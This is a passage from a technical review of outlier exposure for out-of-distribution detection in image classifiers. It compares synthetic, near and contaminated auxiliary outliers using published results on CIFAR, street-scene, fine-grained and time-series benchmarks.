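RODEO's outliers and photographs worked equally well on CIFAR-10, whose normal images are everyday photographs. On medical scans, RODEO did better by 26 points for head CT and 17 for Covid-19. A network can tell a photograph from a scan without learning anything about anatomy, but it has to learn the finer details of normal scans to reject an edited one. Neither kind of outlier worked well on MVTec-AD's factory images.

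Dream-OOD scored 14 points below photographs on average, which conflicts with Du and colleagues' more favourable result. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that Dream-OOD's pictures often differ in style from the normal images because of the generator's training data. The two experiments also differ in that Du and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a hundred classes, while Mirzaei and colleagues used adversarial training, which makes the most harmful small pixel changes to each image so that the detector learns to resist tampering.

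Adversarial training lowers scores on untampered images, including those in the table. Liznerski and colleagues trained without it, using photographs as outliers, and got about 96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% here. The methods could therefore rank differently for a detector that doesn't need to resist tampering.

Blended images probably did poorly because a blend of a normal image and an ImageNet photograph still shows part of the normal object, so the detector learns to reject some of what it should accept. The blends that worked for Yao and colleagues combined two outliers and contained no normal image.

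### Objects painted into street scenes

A driving system has to find unfamiliar objects within a scene, so a label for the whole picture isn't enough. Object detectors draw boxes around things they know and learn to treat everything else as background, so they may overlook a suitcase on the road. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) adds such objects to photographs of streets. ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 things that are unusual on streets, and Stable Diffusion drew them in place of existing objects or on empty road.

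The detector then trains on these scenes with one extra class for all unfamiliar objects, whereas ordinary OE trains toward a uniform output. The researchers tested it on real obstacles and measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds objects, places boxes accurately and avoids false boxes. The columns show the share of edited images they kept, with the total number of training images held constant.

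| Test | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 40.4% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| LostAndFound | 5.2% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4% | 26.1% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| RoadObstacle | 12.0% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 48.7% |

The first quarter of the edited images gave most of the benefit and barely reduced performance on familiar objects. The baseline detector, trained without outliers, has no class for unfamiliar objects, so the researchers counted every box it predicted as one. VOS did even worse than this baseline. In a related test on RoadObstacle, VOS found 3% of the obstacles, while the detector trained on edited scenes found 85%.

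The painted objects don't have to match the real ones closely. Twenty of the 90 types also appear in the test sets, and removing them lowered precision by at most 1.5 points for a standard detector. For a detector that also uses text, removing them lowered precision on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, but removing twenty types that don't appear in the test sets lowered it by 4.1 points. The drop therefore seems to come more from reduced variety than from losing the matching objects.

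Checking the edits mattered more. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew another car when prompted for a penguin. Ilyas and colleagues used a second model, Grounding DINO, to find these failures, correct the boxes and drop edits that contained no object. It found 1,307 redrawn cars, and restoring the originals raised precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

The method did less well on RoadAnomaly, whose web pictures have unusual viewpoints and sometimes show flocks of sheep, whereas the training scenes had at most three painted objects each. The main experiments show that painted outliers work, but not that they are as good as real ones, because no detector in those experiments was trained on photographs of real obstacles.

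### Textures and fractals

Textures and fractals fall between noise and photographs. They have edges and patterns at many scales, as photographs do, but usually show no recognisable object. This makes them plausible auxiliary outliers, and fractals are also easy to produce in any quantity. However, there seems to be no published experiment that compares training on either kind as auxiliary outliers with training on the same number of photographs.

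Studies often use fractals for purposes other than as auxiliary outliers. *ARES* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses PixMix to blend fractals into the training images, but each mixed image keeps its class label. A picture of a dog with a fractal blended in is still labelled a dog, so the network learns to accept fractal patterns, whereas outlier exposure would train it to reject them. ARES also trains on outliers, but it creates them later as vectors in feature space. Good results from such methods are therefore not evidence that fractals work as auxiliary outliers.

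Researchers mostly use textures as test outliers, and training with photographs as outliers already helps a lot in detecting them on small images. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a house-number classifier to web images, its FPR95 on textures fell from 7.2% to 0.2%. Adding textures to a broad set of photographs may therefore help little. A set of only textures or fractals would probably teach a network to reject pictures without objects but leave it confident about unfamiliar animals, though this is a guess based on the results with noise.

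### The kinds compared

| Kind of outlier | What it taught the detector | What it missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | To reject many other photographs, textures and noise | Subtle differences in medical scans | Hendrycks and colleagues; Mirzaei and colleagues |
| House numbers only | About as much as noise | Much of what varied photographs teach | Ma and colleagues |
| Noise | To recognise noise, with some wider benefit for networks trained on very few images | New kinds of outlier | Hendrycks and colleagues; Ma and colleagues |
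| GAN images | A slightly better overall ranking | Most of the improvement that real images gave | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Diffusion images | To reject outliers about as well as with photographs on CIFAR-100 | Many Places365 scenes, and textures with ImageNet classes | Du and colleagues; Liao and colleagues |
| Training images edited by a diffusion model | As much as photographs on CIFAR-10, and more on digits and medical scans | Many factory defects | Mirzaei and colleagues |
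| Objects painted into street scenes | To find and box real obstacles | Many objects in web pictures, including dense groups of animals | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Textures and fractals | Unknown | Unknown | No direct comparison known |

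## How near the outliers should be to the training classes

Photographs make better outliers than noise because a network has to learn something about objects to reject them. By the same reasoning, outliers that closely resemble the training classes, such as other bird species for a bird classifier, should work better still. These near outliers are harder to collect than general photographs, and some may turn out to belong to a training class. Whether they are worth collecting depends on the inputs the system will receive in use, and partly on how "near" is defined.

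### Ways to measure distance

The simplest measure of semantic distance uses class names. WordNet arranges nouns in a hierarchy, where two kinds of sparrow are much closer together than a sparrow and a van.

Feature distance instead compares a trained network's internal representation of an image with its representations of the training images. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines near and far outliers this way and notes that near outliers are hard to detect because they are easily confused with normal data.

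Perceptual similarity is about how alike two images look, whatever they show. A common measure, LPIPS, passes both images through a pre-trained network and adds up the differences at each layer:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\,\lVert f_l(x_1)-f_l(x_2)\rVert^2 .$$

Here f_l(x) is the network's output at layer l, which has height H_l and width W_l. A related measure, FID, compares whole collections by the average and spread of their features.

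Finally, researchers can measure nearness using the confidence of a model trained on the normal data. An outlier is near if the model can't easily distinguish it from a normal image.

These measures can rank the same outliers in opposite orders. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, photographs of house numbers are far away by content, and FID puts them much farther away than CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-10 density estimator that Hendrycks and colleagues tested gave house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training classes. Its AUROC was 52.4% for CIFAR-100 and only 15.8% for house numbers, so someone who used it to pick the nearest outliers would choose house numbers first.

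### Why near outliers should help, and what the theory leaves out

A detector makes most of its mistakes on inputs close to the edge of the normal data. If it trains with birds as the normal data and landscapes as the outliers, it can place its boundary almost anywhere between them without making training errors. Using unfamiliar bird species as the outliers restricts the boundary much more.

Mirzaei and colleagues make this argument precise in a simple model. The normal data, the test outliers and the auxiliary outliers are three round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1. The normal cloud is centred at the origin, the test outliers at a point a and the auxiliary outliers at a′, with an angle θ between the two directions. The best detector for the training data draws a flat boundary halfway between the origin and a′. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, its average error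 on the test data is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2}-\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta\right).$$

The left-hand term counts normal examples that the detector rejects, and the right-hand term counts outliers that it misses. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the error rises as the auxiliary outliers move farther beyond the test outliers, even if an attacker can shift each input slightly.

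The formula gives these results when the test outliers are centred 3 units from the origin:

| Centre of the auxiliary outliers | Normal examples rejected | Test outliers missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test outliers | 6.7% | 6.7% | 98.3% |
| Same direction, twice as far | 0.1% | 50% | 98.3% |
| Same distance, 60 degrees away | 6.7% | 50% | 85.6% |

Moving the auxiliary outliers twice as far away ruins the detector's threshold but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the detector still ranks inputs along the right direction. A user can fix this by setting the threshold on held-out normal data. Outliers in the wrong direction lower the AUROC however near they are, and resetting the threshold doesn't restore it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a better AUROC from near outliers in this model.

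In real networks, the argument for near outliers must depend on direction, meaning the features that the network learns to use. Unfamiliar birds used as outliers can force the network to learn finer features than landscapes do. But a few near outliers cover few directions, so Mirzaei and colleagues recommend outliers that are varied as well as near. Near outliers can even do harm when outliers are very scarce, since the worst single images in Liznerski and colleagues' search often had colours like those of the normal class.

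### Three distances from CIFAR-100

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared outliers at three distances from the training classes. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with the usual uniform target for outliers, which were either house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 images, or generated images designed to look like CIFAR-100 without belonging to any of its classes.

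A GAN produced the near images. Besides the usual aim of fooling a second network, its generator had two further aims. One was a small LPIPS distance from the training images, so that the results would look similar. The other was strong disagreement among six classifiers with different architectures, so that the results would not belong to a known class. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the disagreement as

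$$I(x)=H\!\Big(\tfrac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(x)\Big)-\tfrac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big(p_t(x)\big),$$

where p_t(x) is the prediction of classifier t, T is the number of classifiers and H is entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly. If two classifiers both give a cat and a dog 50% each, I is zero, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. If one gives the cat 90% and the other gives the dog 90%, I is 0.37.

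They trained GANs with different weights on the disagreement term and kept only the images with I between 0.4 and 0.8. Images below that range might belong to a training class, and images above it no longer looked similar to one. The resulting images don't show real things, and in the ImageNet version they look like patches of familiar objects put together in the wrong order.

The main test set was Tiny ImageNet, which none of the networks trained on. The table also gives the AUROC on house numbers.

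| Auxiliary outliers | ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50, house numbers | Wide-ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | Wide-ResNet, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | Not tested | 82.8% | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Generated near images | 84.4% | 87.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% |

The near images gave the best result in every column, and classification accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline. They helped most on house numbers, which they don't resemble. This is evidence that near outliers can improve the boundary in general, not only for test outliers that look like them.

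The order of the other two sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, is less certain. With the Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 beat SVHN by only 0.2 points, and Mukhoti and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. The ResNet's baseline is also slightly suspect, because its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet is identical to its classification accuracy, 79.52%, which could be a copying error.

The outlier sets also differed in ways other than distance. SVHN shows one sort of object and CIFAR-10 shows ten, while the generated images draw on a hundred classes, so variety increased as distance fell. The nearest images were also the only artificial ones. Because the GAN was trained on CIFAR-100 itself, its images probably have the colours and sharpness of the normal data, which leaves the network fewer easy ways to reject them.

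The experiment also lacks a broad set of photographs, which most users would otherwise choose. Its results can be roughly compared with those of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, which was trained with the tiny images as outliers. That classifier's AUROC on house numbers rose from 71.4% to 86.9%, about the level that the near images reached. With CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, its AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The near images raised the ResNet from 79.0% to 81.7% on the same test, and the Wide-ResNet from 80.5% to 84.3%. The networks and training differ, but the near images seem to have matched broad photographs on far outliers and done better on near ones.

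### Why CIFAR-10 helped in one study and hardly at all in another

The gains from using CIFAR-10 as outliers seem to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that it hardly helps a CIFAR-100 classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains were 3.6 points for the ResNet and 1.1 for the Wide-ResNet. The Wide-ResNet's gain might also count as hardly helping, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no figure to compare it with.

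Training length is one likely reason for the rest of the difference. Mukhoti and colleagues trained with outliers for 350 passes over the data, while Hendrycks and colleagues usually fine-tuned for ten. Training with outliers from the start lowered the FPR95 of Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from 9.5% to 6.2%, with outliers as the positive class.

The test outliers differed as well. Hendrycks and colleagues usually averaged over a range of sets, including noise and textures. Tiny ImageNet has several breeds of dog and cat, so some of its images closely resemble images in CIFAR-10. The difference in test outliers can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 also raised the AUROC on house numbers by two to three points.

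### When far outliers are enough

Outliers that are far from both the training classes and the test outliers can still work very well. A house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers learned to reject emojis and also photographed letters, which are much closer to digits. Its FPR95 on letters and other characters fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the same photographs raised the AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. Digits vary much less than animals or vehicles do, so a network may be able to learn precisely what they look like without training on similar outliers.

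Concentrating on near outliers can also weaken detection of other kinds. In a separate experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that the network found hardest. The network got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. They conclude that hard or near examples don't necessarily teach a detector everything it needs. They give no figures, but the result makes sense, because giving more weight to confusing photographs leaves less for inputs that look like nothing in particular.

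### Removing easy cues

On text, by contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to be closer to the training text. For a language model that works one character at a time, they converted Wikipedia text to lower case and removed characters that never occur in the normal data. Otherwise a capital letter or an unusual symbol could be enough to identify an outlier.

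This kind of nearness concerns format rather than meaning, since converting a Wikipedia sentence to lower case does not change its subject. It is also easy to achieve because it needs no new data. For images, the equivalent would be to crop, resize and compress both collections in the same way.

Two of Hendrycks and colleagues' image results may show how much the outliers' nearness to the training classes matters. They exposed two classifiers to ImageNet-22K and tested each on unfamiliar classes of the same general type as its training classes. The AUROC rose from 72.8% to 97.9% for the Tiny ImageNet classifier on other ImageNet classes, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% for the Places365 scene classifier on other scenes.

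The large gain could have come from the network learning to tell unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, and ImageNet-22K probably has many images that resemble those test outliers. But the network may instead have learned to recognise differences in how the images were prepared. Tiny ImageNet's images are small and already cropped, and the researchers could crop the other ImageNet images in the same way only where they knew the object's position. Such a cue would not have helped the scene classifier, because its test outliers came from the same source as its normal data.

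### Unfamiliar species and models

Near test outliers are a particular problem for fine-grained classifiers, whose classes are all of one kind. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) used collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds to build four tests. Each classifier learned 90 to 200 classes from one collection. The fine test outliers came from 12 to 55 held-out classes in the same collection, such as unfamiliar bird species, and the coarse ones came from the other three collections.

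They used WebVision, a large set of web photographs, as auxiliary outliers. They first removed 491,000 images related to any of the four subjects, so nothing in the remaining 1.9 million closely resembled the test outliers. The table gives the share of outliers each detector caught (100% minus FPR95) while accepting 95% of normal images. The figures are averages over three random choices of held-out classes.

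| Normal data | Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | Plain OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Coarse | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft | Fine | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Cars | Coarse | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars | Fine | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | Coarse | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Butterflies | Fine | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | Coarse | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% |
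| Birds | Fine | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

Plain OE made the bird classifier very good at rejecting cars and aircraft, but slightly worse at rejecting unfamiliar birds. The same happened with all four collections. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the features of a network trained without outliers. The web photographs surrounded the coarse outliers, but many fine outliers lay near or among the normal classes, where there were hardly any web photographs.

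Picking the hardest photographs from the pool didn't solve the problem, since the hardest images in a far pool are still far from the normal data. A variant of OE that picks outliers this way caught 2.3 points fewer unfamiliar birds and 4.9 points fewer unfamiliar cars than a classifier trained without outliers.

MixOE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, creates nearer outliers by mixing each auxiliary photograph with a normal image. It either blends the two or pastes a piece of one into the other, which is the version in the table. If the normal image contributes a share m, the training target is

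$$\tilde y = m\,y+(1-m)\,u,$$

where y puts all the probability on the correct class and u spreads it evenly over all K classes. With 200 bird species and m = 0.6, the target confidence is 0.6 + 0.4/200, or about 0.60. The network therefore learns to lose confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a bird.

The gradual target probably explains why mixing worked well here but badly in Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison, where the detector had to reject blends of normal images and ImageNet photographs outright. MixOE also improved classification accuracy by about one point on average, while plain OE lowered it by 0.3 points.

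Nearer outliers account for only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also improved detection of fine outliers by mixing only normal images with one another, though by less than with MixOE. Mixing normal images rarely helped with coarse outliers, so the web photographs were still necessary for those. For birds, MixOE scored six points lower than plain OE on coarse outliers.

Even with MixOE, the detector missed almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar birds. A blend of a bird and a building lies between the two in a network's feature space, but it doesn't show the beak or plumage of another species. *BootOOD* (2025) argues more generally that even a carefully chosen auxiliary set may not match the fine distinctions between the normal classes.

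### Generated images at the boundary

Image generators offer another way to get near outliers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make them for CLIP with a method called SynOOD:

1. A model that can describe pictures lists the things in a training photograph other than its main object. For a panda, these might be bamboo and a railing.
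2. Stable Diffusion repaints the photograph with these things as the prompt.
3. An ordinary classifier scores how much the result still looks like a training class. SynOOD uses the gradient of this score to adjust the noise from which the diffusion model starts, and repaints the picture. It does this three times.

Bamboo gradually replaces the panda, while the setting and style of the photograph stay the same. Li, Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder, along with the embeddings of some of the outlier labels. With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, they compared these images with images that a diffusion model generated directly from the outlier labels. The results are averages over four far test sets, and normal images are the positive class for FPR95.

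| Images used for fine-tuning | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Pictures drawn from the outlier labels | 95.0% | 21.9% |
| Near-boundary images | 97.0% | 14.3% |

The near-boundary images reduced the error about three times as much as the other images. This may be partly because they share backgrounds and image quality with the training photographs, which removes easy cues, just as the text processing did.

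On the OpenOOD sets, SynOOD's near-boundary images lowered the FPR95 more for far test outliers (from 25.7% to 17.1%) than for near ones (from 74.7% to 71.7%). The AUROC rose by about two points for both. Nearness to the training classes doesn't explain why the FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 12.1% on Places but stayed at 20.5% on SUN, since both sets consist of scenes.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 100,000 images, and performance declined slightly when they used more than 50,000. They attribute the decline to adjusting too many of the outlier labels, which made the detector worse on easy outliers.

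*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, another recent method, generates outliers mainly to help detect near test classes. It had less success on far test sets, where it was competitive but not the best. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ASH had a higher AUROC on textures, although it only adjusts an already trained network and needs no outliers.

### Training at one distance and testing at the other

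In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) used 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, sounds and movements. Each dataset in turn supplied the normal data. Near outliers came from other datasets of the same type, and far outliers came from datasets of different types. They always trained with near outliers and tested on far ones, or the reverse, so that a resemblance between auxiliary and test outliers could not easily explain an improvement.

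Each detector was trained on far outliers and tested on near ones, or the reverse. The table gives FPR95, with normal data as the positive class. The UCR archive has one measurement per time step, and the UEA archive has several.

| Archive | Training outliers | Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | With auxiliary outliers | With MixOE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | Far | Near | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
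| UCR | Near | Far | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA | Far | Near | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UEA | Near | Far | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Far outliers improved near detection in both archives, though the gain on UCR was tiny. Near outliers made far detection worse on UEA, but only for a mixed group of less common data types, where FPR95 rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. FPR95 fell slightly in each of the five largest types. We would expect roughly this pattern if near outliers had taught the detector about some directions but not about others.

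Lunardi and colleagues point out that the pool of near outliers was also smaller and less varied than the pool of far ones, so distance may not have caused the harm. Adding MixOE, which increases variety, removed the harm. The experiment also has no condition in which training and test outliers are at the same distance. It shows that training on far outliers can help detect near ones, but not how much more training on near outliers would have helped.

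These detectors use a different outlier loss, which pushes auxiliary recordings away from normal ones and from each other. Standard OE, with the MSP as the score, did much worse. After training on far outliers, it had an FPR95 of 76.1% on UEA's near test outliers, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary classifier.

### Choosing a distance for the outliers you expect

If the system will receive many kinds of unrelated inputs, the safest basis is a broad set of photographs far from the training classes. Such a set was enough to detect coarse outliers almost perfectly in three of Zhang and colleagues' four tests, and it takes little effort to collect. A broad set is also needed for noise and corrupted inputs, and there the hardest examples should not get too much weight.

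If the likely outliers are new members of the same family, such as unfamiliar species or new types of defect, general photographs will help little. Sun, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023), in *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Defect Classification and Inspection*, recommend auxiliary outliers that resemble the expected new defects. Since no images of those defects exist yet, they suggest leaving out one known type of defect and using it as the outlier set.

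They illustrate the advice with handwritten digits. A detector that treated zeros and ones as normal, and trained on eights and nines as outliers, caught between 80% and 89% of the other digits, depending on the digits and the score. Training instead on zeros and ones with small adversarial changes to their pixels did not teach it to detect twos and threes. The altered images were extremely close to the normal data pixel by pixel, but lacked the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. One drawback of leaving out a known class is that the detector will tend to flag it as new.

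Many systems will receive both near and far outliers. For these systems, a broad auxiliary set with a smaller share of near outliers seems best, although none of these experiments varied that share directly. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that a pool of fixed size works better when some of its outliers are more informative. If near outliers are unavailable, MixOE is a reasonable substitute, since it improved fine-grained detection on all four collections.

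Before collecting near outliers, the user also has to decide what each class includes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a leopard shown to a classifier with a cat class. For some purposes the right answer is "cat", and for others the classifier should abstain. If the answer should be "cat", leopards don't belong in the auxiliary set.

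## Images of the training classes in the auxiliary set

Pools of web images usually contain some images that clearly belong to a training class, such as house cats when the classifier has a cat class. Outlier exposure then trains the classifier to be unsure about them. Researchers call such images contamination. The clean fraction π is the share of the pool that is truly out-of-distribution, so the contaminated share is 1 − π. All FPR95 values below treat normal images as the positive class.

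### How the training classes get into a pool

A crawler can easily collect millions of images, but someone then has to find the ones that belong to a training class. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted the images of CIFAR classes in the test sets of collections that researchers usually treat as containing only outliers.

| Collection | Test images | Showing a CIFAR-10 class | Showing a CIFAR-100 class |
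|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

The contamination depends on the training classes as much as on the pool. LSUN has almost no overlap with CIFAR-10, but about a quarter of it overlaps with CIFAR-100, probably because CIFAR-100 has classes such as beds, chairs and bridges.

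Many of these images are hard to find by their labels. Tiny ImageNet has no class called "dog", but it has six breeds of dog, and a filter that looks for exact class names would keep them all. Labels also describe only one thing in a picture, so a photograph of a dog sitting in a bucket may have the label "bucket". Yang and colleagues therefore had to go through the remaining classes by hand.

### Contradictory targets

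An unlabelled dog in the pool has the uniform distribution as its target, while the labelled dogs in the training data have the target "dog". The two targets don't pull equally hard. The derivative of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class k is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\Big[-\tfrac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j\Big]=p_k-\tfrac1K ,$$

where p_k is the probability of that class. With ten classes, the loss pushes down the top logit of a dog at 0.99 confidence with a force of 0.89. For a true outlier at 0.30 confidence, the force is only 0.20. Contaminated images therefore have more influence on training, image for image, than the outliers that the user wanted. On a labelled dog at 0.99, the classification loss pushes the other way with a force of just 0.01.

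As confidence falls, the upward force grows and the downward force shrinks until they balance at the optimal confidence for the training objective, (1 + λr/K)/(1 + λr), where r is again the ratio of auxiliary to normal density. If 30% of the pool is dogs that look like those in CIFAR-10, where dogs make up 10% of the training data, then r = 3. With λ = 0.5 and K = 10, the optimal confidence for a dog is 1.15/2.5 = 0.46.

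Even then, an ideal network would be more confident on dogs than on true outliers, whose target is 0.10. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.46 would separate them perfectly. The damage that experiments find must therefore come partly from imperfect learning. Contamination narrows the gap between the two targets, so errors on individual images are more likely to give an outlier higher confidence than a dog.

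### How much contamination costs

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage by deliberately contaminating a pool. They kept 25,000 CIFAR training images as labelled data and mixed the other 25,000, without their labels, into 300K Random Images. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained network for 50 epochs and tested it on six outlier datasets, averaging the results over five random seeds. The set-up comes from *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), which provides a second measurement. The table gives the mean FPR95 of plain OE from both papers, with the 2022 averages calculated from that paper's results on five test sets.

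| Clean fraction | CIFAR-10, Fukuda and Aizawa | CIFAR-10, Katz-Samuels and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Fukuda and Aizawa | CIFAR-100, Katz-Samuels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.6% | Not tested | 50.5% | Not tested |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 9.0% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| 0.1 | 16.8% | 17.9% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| 0.05 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 82.3% | 75.4% |
| No auxiliary outliers | 33.4% | 50.0% | 74.7% | 79.9% |

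Light contamination did very little harm. When a tenth of the auxiliary pool came from the training classes, the FPR95 rose by less than half a point on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, even using a pool that was 95% contaminated was better than using no outliers.

On CIFAR-100, Fukuda and Aizawa found that heavy contamination was worse than using no outliers at all, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues found a small benefit. The two groups' baselines use different scores. The 79.9% is for the MSP, while Fukuda and Aizawa use the energy score throughout, which is

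$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)} .$$

The energy score is usually lower for normal images. With this score, the ordinary classifier of Katz-Samuels and colleagues has an FPR95 of 72.1%, and a heavily contaminated pool no longer looks worthwhile in their results either. The energy score may also be a slightly unfair way to judge plain OE, because the OE loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

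Contamination also lowered classification accuracy slightly. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Katz-Samuels and colleagues was 76.0% accurate before fine-tuning, 75.0% after training with a clean pool, and 73.6% after training with a pool that was 5% clean.

In these experiments, lowering the clean fraction adds harmful images to each batch and also leaves far fewer useful ones. Each batch contained 128 images from the pool, so at a clean fraction of 0.05 only about six were true outliers. A run with six clean outliers per batch and no contamination would separate the two effects, but neither group reports one.

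### Evenly mixed contamination and real pools

In both experiments, the contaminating images came equally from all the training classes. In a scraped pool, they are more likely to come from a few classes, because people photograph dogs far more often than frogs.

Under the formula for the ideal confidence, if a tenth of the pool is images of the training classes, spread evenly across them, r is 0.1 for every class and the ideal confidence on normal images falls only to 0.96. If those images are all dogs, r is 1 for dogs and their ideal confidence falls to 0.70, while that of the other classes stays at 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images must then accept at least half the dogs, since dogs are a tenth of the data. The FPR95 could therefore rise much more than the half-point in the table, and the average accuracy would not show how much worse the results were for dogs.

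Held-back CIFAR images are also harsher than real contamination because nothing distinguishes them from the labelled images. A scraped photo of a dog usually differs from a CIFAR one in cropping, sharpness or compression, and a network can use these differences to meet both targets. It would then stay confident about CIFAR dogs but learn to reject dogs from other sources, which is a problem for a system that will receive photos from many cameras.

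Detectors respond strongly to such cues. Yang and colleagues tested how well ODIN, a detector that uses no auxiliary outliers, tells CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet. When they changed how they shrank the Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN's FPR95 rose from 14.3% to 49.9%. When they also counted Tiny ImageNet images of dogs, cats and other CIFAR-10 classes as normal, it rose only to 55.0%.

Their experiments with OE are closer to practice because the contamination occurred naturally. They used the Tiny ImageNet training set as the pool and trained networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, OE lowered the mean FPR95 from 58.3% to 50.5%, but accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the FPR95 only from 81.5% to 80.1%, and accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.5%.

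These accuracy losses are larger than those Katz-Samuels and colleagues reported with pools that were up to 95% contaminated. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the images of the training classes in the pool, but training from scratch and using twice as many pool images as labelled ones in each batch may also have contributed. When they filtered the pool automatically, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered by only half a point, so either the filter missed most of the contamination or much of the loss had another cause.

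### Removing images before training

The safest filter removes exact copies of the training images, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with 80 Million Tiny Images. It never removes a useful outlier, but it leaves all other photographs of the training classes in the auxiliary set.

Filtering by class name removes many more images of the training classes if the pool has labels and the user includes narrower terms such as dog breeds. It can still miss an image of a dog labelled "bucket". The user has to decide how broadly to define each class, because removing everything related to dogs would also remove wolves and foxes, which are among the most useful near outliers for a dog class.

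A classifier trained on the normal data can filter an unlabeled pool by removing the images it classifies most confidently. But an ordinary classifier is also confident about many true outliers. If the network classifies a wolf as a dog with 0.95 confidence, the filter would remove that image, even though outlier exposure is supposed to correct such mistakes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, show how this trade-off depends on the pool. Their classifier has an extra output for outliers. Before each pass over the data, they draw 400,000 pool images, rank them from hardest to easiest by this output, skip a set share of the hardest, and train on the next 100,000. They also make small adversarial changes to half the outliers in each batch. With the 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool, the mean FPR95 on unaltered test outliers was:

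| Share of the hardest images skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 12.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 75% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

For house numbers, which hardly overlap with the pool, skipping any of the hardest images made results worse. For CIFAR-100, skipping an eighth of them cut the error by more than a third, but skipping more lost some of that improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the pool. When they used a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none was best for all three datasets, and the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.5%. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they didn't count the near-duplicates.

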